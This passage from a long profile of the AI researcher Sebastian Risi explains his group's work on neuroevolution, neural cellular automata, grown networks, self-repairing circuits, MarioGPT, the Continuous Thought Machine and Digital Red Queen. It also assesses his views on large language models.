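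The method also had no genomic bottleneck. Each of the robot's 12,288 connections had five coefficients, so evolution had to find 61,440 numbers, five times as many as if it had evolved the weights directly. In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning* (2020), Palm, Najarro and Risi made many connections share a few rules. Evolution then had to find both the rules and which connection should use which, and the networks performed poorly. Joachim Winther Pedersen and Risi had more success by starting with many rules and merging similar ones during evolution, which improved generalisation.

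### Growing buildings and machines in Minecraft

A neural cellular automaton has a much smaller description relative to the size of what it produces. It is a grid of cells in which the same small neural network updates each cell from the state of its neighbours. In 2020 Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues trained such automata to grow a flat image from one pixel. *Growing 3D Artefacts and Functional Machines with Neural Cellular Automata* (Sudhakaran, Grbic and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to three dimensions in the building game Minecraft.

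Each cell holds a block type, a number that determines whether it is alive, and 10 or 12 hidden numbers for passing information on. At every step, the network reads the cell and the 26 around it and calculates a change. The program skips a random half of the changes so that the cells don't have to act in unison. Growth starts from one living cell and runs for roughly 50 to 65 steps. The program then compares the result with a target structure and improves the network by gradient descent, so this is one of Risi's projects that involves no evolution.

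Empty space caused trouble in training. The largest target, a cathedral, has 3,584 blocks in a grid of 27,621 cells, so a network that predicted air everywhere would be right 87% of the time. Sudhakaran and colleagues therefore scored air and solid blocks separately and added a penalty for getting the overall shape wrong:

penalty = (union − overlap) / union

If the target and the grown structure each have 100 blocks and share 80 positions, their union has 120 positions and the penalty is 40/120, or about 0.33.

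Some of the grown structures were identical or almost identical to their targets, including buildings with detailed interiors. An apartment building used 50 types of block, and a jungle temple had a working arrow trap, but the cathedral had many stray blocks. The automata also grew two moving machines, a small flying machine and a 137-block caterpillar. When the researchers cut the caterpillar in half, an automaton trained on damaged examples regrew 99% of the blocks, compared with 30% for one without that training.

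These automata copy human-made designs, and each new design needs its own training. Nothing in the training rewards a machine for moving, so the caterpillar works only because the copy is accurate. When the automata repair themselves, they likewise return to a stored shape. According to Jensen, Risi hoped that the same principle might one day coordinate a thousand drones or a million surgical nanobots, though he admitted that this sounds like science fiction.

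### Neural developmental programs

The next step was to grow the neural network itself. An intermediate method, HyperNCA (2022), grew a three-dimensional pattern and read it off as a table of weights, but the growth took no account of how the network was connected. In a neural developmental program, every neuron runs a copy of the same small program and communicates only with the neurons it is connected to. ES-HyperNEAT could also work out where neurons should go, but it calculated the finished layout without any growth. The version that Najarro and colleagues trained by evolution works like this:

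1. Start with a single neuron, which carries a list of numbers describing its state.
2. Let connected neurons exchange and update their states, for enough rounds that information can cross the whole network.
3. Feed each neuron's state to a small network that decides whether the neuron divides. A new neuron connects to its parent and the parent's neighbours.
4. For each pair of neurons, feed both states to another small network, which sets the weight between them. Weak connections can be removed.
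5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then test the finished network on the task and use its score to improve the program.

To balance a pole on a cart, a program with 162 parameters grew a network from one neuron to 2, 4, 5 and finally 10, with 33 connections. The network got the maximum score of 500 in all 100 trials. Landing a simulated spacecraft was harder. A program with 868 parameters grew a network of 16 neurons and 78 connections, which averaged 116 points, well short of the 200 that counts as a solution. Its scores varied widely between landings.

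A second version, trained by gradient descent, classified small images of handwritten digits with 93% accuracy after 48 growth steps and 91% after 64. On the spacecraft task, its score peaked at 130 with 48 steps and fell to 110 with 128, so a program also needs a way to determine when to stop growing.

All these programs have more parameters than the networks they grow have connections. The pole-balancing program has about five parameters per connection and the spacecraft program about eleven, whereas the genomic bottleneck requires far fewer parameters than connections. Because every neuron uses the same program, running it for longer would eventually produce more connections than parameters, but the tests gave no reason to expect a larger network to perform better. The experiments showed that growth by local rules can produce a working controller, but they didn't test whether a bottleneck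 helps a network generalise.

The 2023 programs also grew the same network regardless of what happened to the agent. Two 2024 papers developed the method further. *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* describes "lifelong" developmental programs, in which growth starts from a random or empty network and depends on experience and activity in the network. Spontaneous activity can organise the network before it starts its task, much as in a developing brain. *Growing Artificial Neural Networks for Control*, by Nisioti, Plantec and colleagues, addresses how to keep neurons different from one another as they multiply. When a cell divides or changes, it briefly prevents its neighbours from doing the same.

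### Where evolution beats reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward, is the main alternative to neuroevolution for controlling robots. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on tasks that build on earlier ones. In one, a network had to tell whether the number of ones among its inputs was odd, first with two inputs and then with up to six. NEAT and CMA-ES, which evolves only weights, completed every level, while PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, never got past the first. PPO did solve the six-input problem when given it directly, so its difficulty was with the sequence of tasks.

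The results were similar in a maze, where a simple robot had to pass seven markers in the right order. NEAT reached five on average, HyperNEAT and CMA-ES about three, and PPO one. But with a four-legged robot, NEAT also got stuck at the first marker. None of the methods could handle both a complicated body and a sequence of tasks. The study left out reinforcement learning methods designed for transfer, so its results apply more to PPO than to reinforcement learning as a whole.

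HyperNEAT's results weaken the case for growing networks from compact descriptions. HyperNEAT fell behind as the logic problems became harder, probably because a small change to an indirect encoding can alter the whole network and destroy what it had already learned. These large changes helped it escape a dead end in a simple maze where PPO got stuck, but they didn't help in a larger maze or with the four-legged robot. Nisioti and colleagues suggest looking for encodings that allow such large changes and can also build on earlier solutions.

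*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up from Risi's group with GROW-AI funding, also measured forgetting. Networks faced either twenty tasks in a row or two alternating tasks, with no signal when the task changed. Each method's score was how well it learned a task minus how much of that performance it later lost. A method that reaches 0.9 and ends at 0.4 has lost 0.5, so it scores 0.4. This time the comparison included three versions of PPO built for changing tasks.

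Evolution strategies scored best in 8 of 18 settings, by a statistically significant margin over every reinforcement learning method. No reinforcement learning method had a comparable win over evolution. A genetic algorithm learned new tasks best in 10 settings but always forgot more than the evolution strategy. The researchers attribute the evolution strategies' results to testing randomly altered copies of a network, which favours weights that still work after small changes. Such weights are more likely to lie close to a solution for the next task. Methods with more overlap between the solutions to successive tasks also scored better, which fits this explanation.

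Reinforcement learning did better on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, even when the task never changed. When the researchers reversed the effect of the controls in two classic tasks, the evolution strategy learned only one of the two arrangements. The experiments strengthen the case for evolution in changing environments, but they don't provide evidence for growth because they evolved the networks' weights directly, in some cases more than a million of them.

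### Repairing radiation-damaged chips

The most practical use of the growth research so far is in hardware. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic can be changed after manufacture. Each gate looks up its output in a small table in memory. For a two-input AND gate, the table lists 0, 0, 0, 1 for inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. If radiation flips the last entry, the gate always outputs 0. Spacecraft use these chips, and engineers usually protect them by adding spare copies of the circuit or by reprogramming them, which CORDIS describes as costly and slow.

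*Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (Barylli, Béna and colleagues, 2026), with Risi as senior author, describes a repair rule trained in simulation. Every gate runs the same small neural network, exchanges information only with the gates it is wired to, and rewrites its own table. The researchers used gradient descent to train the rule, but the trained rule makes repairs without gradients.

To test repair on its own, they gave the rule a working circuit for adding numbers and corrupted the tables of many gates at once. The rule restored more than 99.99% of the output bits, even when the damage was up to five times as extensive as in training. Repair took 26 rounds of communication, whereas retraining the circuit by gradient descent took 300 steps. The repaired circuits usually had different tables from the originals but still computed the same sums. This is an advance on the Minecraft caterpillar,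 which could only regrow its old shape.

Permanent faults were harder, because the rule had to work around dead gates. After losing 10% of its gates at once, a circuit recovered to about 97% accuracy. The rule could also build circuits from scratch, with 96% accuracy for addition and 84% for multiplication, about the same as gradient descent. When every circuit had different wiring, the rule learned to reverse a string of bits but failed to learn exact arithmetic. A rule trained on varied wiring worked on circuits wider than those in its training, but not reliably on deeper ones.

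Barylli and colleagues call the work a proof of principle. Their circuits have hundreds of gates, while commercial chips have thousands to millions. The simulated faults affected only the gates' tables, but on a real chip radiation could also damage the repair network.

The Proof of Concept grant is meant to take the method towards hardware. Risi leads the project, with Eleni Nisioti as co-investigator, according to IT University of Copenhagen's *Self-healing Circiuits*. They plan to run the repair rule inside the FPGA's own memory, so that the chip can reconfigure itself as faults occur. The project still has to run the rule on a physical chip, show that it uses less energy than spare circuits, and make it reliable enough for a space mission.

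## Companies, Sakana AI and his views on large language models

Risi also took his methods outside the university, first through FinchBeak, a company that made casual and educational social games with AI. His early biography at the IT University of Copenhagen lists him as a co-founder. In FinchBeak's Facebook game Petalz, players bred flowers much as Picbreeder's visitors bred images. Risi, Lehman and D'Ambrosio (2012), in *Combining Search-Based Procedural Content Generation and Social Gaming*, describe a marketplace where players sold seeds to one another for virtual currency at prices they set themselves. They wanted to find out whether a one-off evolved object could have economic value in a game. Risi, Lehman and colleagues (2016), in *Petalz*, report more than 1,900 registered users and 38,646 different flowers, or about 20 per user. Petalz showed that casual players can breed game content,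 but its audience was too small for a Facebook game to show that large numbers of players want to.

### Generated levels and MarioGPT

Petalz is an example of procedural content generation, which means making game content by algorithm instead of by hand. In *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* (2019, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020), Risi and the games researcher Julian Togelius applied the idea to training AI. A program trained on a single level can memorise the right moves and then fail when a platform moves. If an algorithm supplies a new level every time, memorising no longer helps, and the program has to learn something more general. How well this works depends heavily on the algorithm, because the program practises only on the kinds of level the algorithm can produce.

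*MarioGPT* (Sudhakaran, González-Duque and colleagues, 2023) generates Super Mario levels from requests in plain English. It is based on DistilGPT2, a compressed version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained further on 37 existing levels. Each tile became a character, such as E for an enemy, and the model learned to predict the next tile from the previous 50 columns. A second language model turns a request such as "many pipes, no enemies" into a list of numbers that guides each prediction. A program described the training levels by counting tiles, so nobody had to write the descriptions by hand. Five pipes within 50 columns are "many" and two are "some". The model also draws a player's likely route through the level.

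Sudhakaran and colleagues tested whether MarioGPT's levels were playable by having a strong Mario-playing program try 250 of them. It finished 88.4%, compared with about 31% of the levels from an LSTM, an older kind of network with a built-in memory. MarioGPT's levels matched the requested number of blocks 92% of the time and the requested number of enemies 68% of the time. Much of the success came from starting with a pretrained language model. MarioGPT predicted 93% of tiles correctly, compared with 31% for the same network trained from scratch, although the researchers did little to tune the network trained from scratch.

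They then combined the generator with novelty search. The program replaced a random stretch of a level and kept the result if the predicted route was unlike those already in its archive. After 300 levels, the routes covered about 78% of the possible positions. But variety levelled off after 350 to 400 generations, so the system did not produce the endless novelty the researchers were aiming for. When its randomness was set low, the generator also reproduced training levels almost exactly.

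### modl.ai

Risi co-founded modl.ai with Holmgård and Togelius about 2018, and the MarioGPT paper lists both the company and the university as his affiliations. The company's team page lists the three with Georgios Yannakakis, Lars Henriksen and Benedikte Mikkelsen.

Unlike MarioGPT, which generates levels, modl.ai makes bots that play games. In *modl.ai*, an interview published by 80.lv, Holmgård and the lead engineer Ricardo Sisnett describe bots that play an unfinished game for as long as the developer wants, looking for crashes, glitches and slowdowns. Studios can script such tests, but a script breaks when the game changes, which happens constantly during development. One of the company's bots learns during the test session and needs no training beforehand. Others learn to imitate people from records of which buttons players pressed in which situations, and can then serve as opponents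 when no human is available. Holmgård leaves it to human testers to judge whether a game is fun.

The company had 34 staff at the time of the interview and has raised outside investment. Risi's current role there is unclear. His biography on the website of the textbook he wrote with Tang and colleagues lists posts at the university and Sakana AI but doesn't mention modl.ai.

### Sakana AI and the Continuous Thought Machine

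Sakana AI was about two years old when it raised 32 billion yen (200 million dollars) in 2025, at a valuation of 2.7 billion dollars. In its announcement, the company argued that intelligence evolved under scarcity and that a country with limited resources shouldn't try to win by spending more on computing. For example, it uses evolution to combine existing models instead of training another very large one from scratch. It also sells AI systems to banks and is expanding into defence and manufacturing.

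Risi is a research scientist at Sakana AI, where he studies how collective intelligence can make AI more adaptive and creative. His start date is unknown, but the May 2025 paper on the Continuous Thought Machine already lists Sakana AI as his first affiliation and the IT University of Copenhagen as his second.

That paper, by Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Thought Machines*, introduced a network that works with the timing of its neurons' activity. Most artificial neurons turn their inputs into a single number and keep no record of earlier ones. The Continuous Thought Machine (CTM) runs for many internal steps, or "ticks", even when its input is a still image:

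1. A shared network combines the neurons' current activity with information from the input and sends each neuron a signal.
2. Each neuron keeps a history of its recent signals, typically between 10 and 100, and feeds it through a small network of its own to set its next activity.
3. The model measures how closely selected pairs of neurons have risen and fallen together since the first tick.
4. It uses some of these measurements to produce an answer and others to choose which part of the input to look at next.
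5. It returns to step 1.

The measurement in step 3 is called synchronisation. In its simplest form, for neurons i and j after t ticks, it is

S = (1/√t) · Σ zi · zj

where zi and zj are the two activities at each tick. Suppose both neurons go 1, −1, 1, −1. The products are all 1, so S = 4/√4 = 2. If the second neuron does the exact opposite, S is −2, and if it goes 1, 1, −1, −1, the products cancel and S is 0. Hebb's learning rule, which Risi used in his plastic networks, relies on the same product of two activities. There it changes the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the model reads its answer from the products.

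Darlow and colleagues trained the CTM by gradient descent, without evolution. The model gives an answer at every tick, and its training error is the average of the error at its best tick and the error at the tick where it was most certain. Training therefore rewards the model for being certain when it is right, whichever tick that is. This allows it to stop early on an easy image and continue with a hard one.

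The hardest test was a maze, shown as an image with no information about the position of each part. The model had to list up to 100 moves from start to finish. On mazes of the size used in training, the CTM was almost perfect, even on longer routes when the researchers restarted it from the point it had reached. Its accuracy declined on mazes about two and a half times as wide. The best LSTM began to fail after about 20 moves, despite having more parameters.

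In another task, the model received a sequence of 64 values, each 1 or −1, and had to determine at each position whether the number of −1s so far was odd or even. Some CTMs with 75 or 100 ticks reached 100% accuracy, while the best LSTM reached 67%. But results varied considerably between training runs, and one CTM that handled typical sequences did poorly on a sequence of all 1s, which should have been the easiest.

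These margins are large, but the baselines were weak. LSTMs date from 1997, and they became unstable when run for many ticks, so part of the gap reflects how hard they are to train in this way. In a memory task, the LSTM did better when each input lasted only one tick. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the CTM chose the right label 72.5% of the time, which Darlow and colleagues acknowledge is not competitive. They had not yet tried it on language. The ticks also have to run one after another, which makes training slow on hardware designed for parallel work. Others are developing the architecture further, as in *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026).

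### Language models that write competing programs

A second Sakana AI project returns to evolution, with a language model supplying the mutations. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with MIT, lists Risi among its seven authors. It uses Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which small programs called warriors share one computer memory. The warriors take turns executing an instruction, and each tries to make the others crash. A warrior can overwrite its opponents' code, or its own, because the memory doesn't separate code from data.

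The method starts with a single warrior. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, receives a short manual and an existing program, which it changes to try to improve how it fights. The new version then battles the earlier champions in simulation. It scores higher the longer it survives and the fewer others survive with it. In a battle of N warriors over T time steps, the programs still running at each step share N/T points. For example, if two warriors fight for 80,000 steps and one crashes after 20,000, the loser gets 0.25 points, half of those available in the first quarter, and the winner gets 1.75.

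The algorithm sorts warriors into a grid by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they touch, and it keeps the best one in each cell, because selecting only the top scorer would soon leave a population of near-copies. At the end of each round, the overall champion joins the list of opponents, so the opposition keeps changing, as in an arms race between species. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

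| Warriors | Human-written warriors beaten |
|---|---|
| One written by the language model at the first attempt | 1.7% on average |
| Eight attempts by the language model, counted together | 22.1% |
| 294 evolved warriors, each bred against one human-written program, counted together | 89.1% |

Evolution's 89% is not directly comparable with the language model's 22%, because the evolved set came from 294 runs of 1,000 iterations each, while the language model had only eight attempts. A fairer test would have given the language model the same number of independent tries. The specialists were also brittle, each beating or drawing with only 27.9% of the human programs on average.

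The arms race reduced that weakness. Over 96 runs, warriors became better at handling human programs they had never met, and one warrior that Kumar and colleagues picked out beat or drew with about 85% of them. Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained just as varied. This trend was weak and appeared only when Kumar and colleagues pooled many runs. They compare it to eyes, which evolved separately in mammals and insects. Using ten past champions as opponents instead of one led to 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

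The researchers chose Core War partly for safety, since its programs can't run outside the simulated machine. They suggest that similar methods could test computer systems for weaknesses before anyone deploys them.

### The textbook

In November 2025, after more than four years of work, Risi and three co-authors released *Neuroevolution: Harnessing Creativity in AI Agent Design* as a free online book. His co-authors are Yujin Tang, a research scientist at Sakana AI; David Ha, the company's co-founder and chief executive; and Risto Miikkulainen, who works at both the University of Texas at Austin and Cognizant. The complexity scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote the foreword. According to the IT University of Copenhagen's announcement, MIT Press was to publish a printed edition in 2026.

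The book covers topics from the basic algorithms to what simulated evolution might reveal about biology. One chapter covers combining neuroevolution with generative AI, including MarioGPT and the merging of existing language models. The book's website has programming exercises, and Miikkulainen taught a university course based on the book in 2024, before it was released.

### Common sense, scale and the "monoculture"

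Risi has publicly questioned the direction of AI research since at least 2021. In Jensen's portrait from August of that year, Risi said that nobody could yet teach machines common sense and AI remained limited to narrow fields and well-defined tasks. His example was a self-driving car that crashed after mistaking a truck's trailer for open road. He gave these limits as a reason for working with games, where programs face unexpected events and can be compared directly with human players.

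In December 2022 Risi told Jensen that ever larger models had produced ground-breaking results, but he doubted that "this method alone" would lead to a more general AI. He based this doubt on the biological argument behind GROW-AI, that a small genetic program can grow a nervous system able to learn quickly from birth.

When the textbook came out in 2025, Risi called AI research "a monoculture of large language models" and said that progress needs a diversity of ideas. He described language models as powerful but limited, and thought that combining them with evolution could be the next big step towards more general and embodied intelligence (intelligence that acts through a body). He also argued that evolution is the only process known to have created real intelligence.

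Risi's 2021 description is now the most outdated. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* describes an agent that finished first in a programming contest with 804 human participants. Such a contest is still a well-defined task, because a computer can score the entries. But another Sakana AI system carries out research from the first idea to the finished paper, and language models answer questions on almost any subject, so "narrow fields" no longer fits. Risi's point about common sense is harder to judge from this evidence, because his example was a machine misreading an unfamiliar physical scene, and programming skill reveals little about how well a machine would interpret one.

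His doubt about scale has held up better. Developers have since improved language models in ways other than making them larger. As Darlow and colleagues note, modern models can generate intermediate text before they answer, which gives them more computation for each question. The extra computation still costs money, so this is not an argument for small budgets. Such methods can support the view that larger models alone are insufficient, but they do not show that the missing part is evolution or growth, Risi's alternative. His own group's experiments have so far given only limited support to the idea that a compact genetic program helps a network generalise.

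The 2025 proposal to combine evolution with language models has the most direct support, some of it from his own papers. In MarioGPT and Digital Red Queen, the language model proposes changes that are likely to work, and evolution tests them and preserves variety. Sakana AI describes other systems of this kind, including one that improves its own code. These successes support using evolution to search for programs and game levels, but they provide no evidence for the more radical part of his research, the idea that networks should grow from a single cell or rewire themselves while in use. The Continuous Thought Machine does depart from language models, but it doesn't use evolution and has been tried only on fairly small problems.

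His argument from nature is weaker than it sounds, because biological evolution shows only that selection can produce intelligence given an enormous number of organisms and hundreds of millions of years. It doesn't show that selection is the quickest route for engineers, who can use gradients. Whether gradient descent has also produced intelligence depends on what counts as "real" intelligence, which critics and developers of language models disagree about. The case for pursuing diverse approaches doesn't depend on the answer. Even if language models keep improving for now, a field that puts nearly all its effort into one approach will have few alternatives ready if progress later stalls.

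Risi's views also match his employer's pitch to investors, which presents Sakana AI as an alternative to brute-force scaling. But he was already questioning scale in 2022, before the company existed, so he didn't adopt these views for the job.
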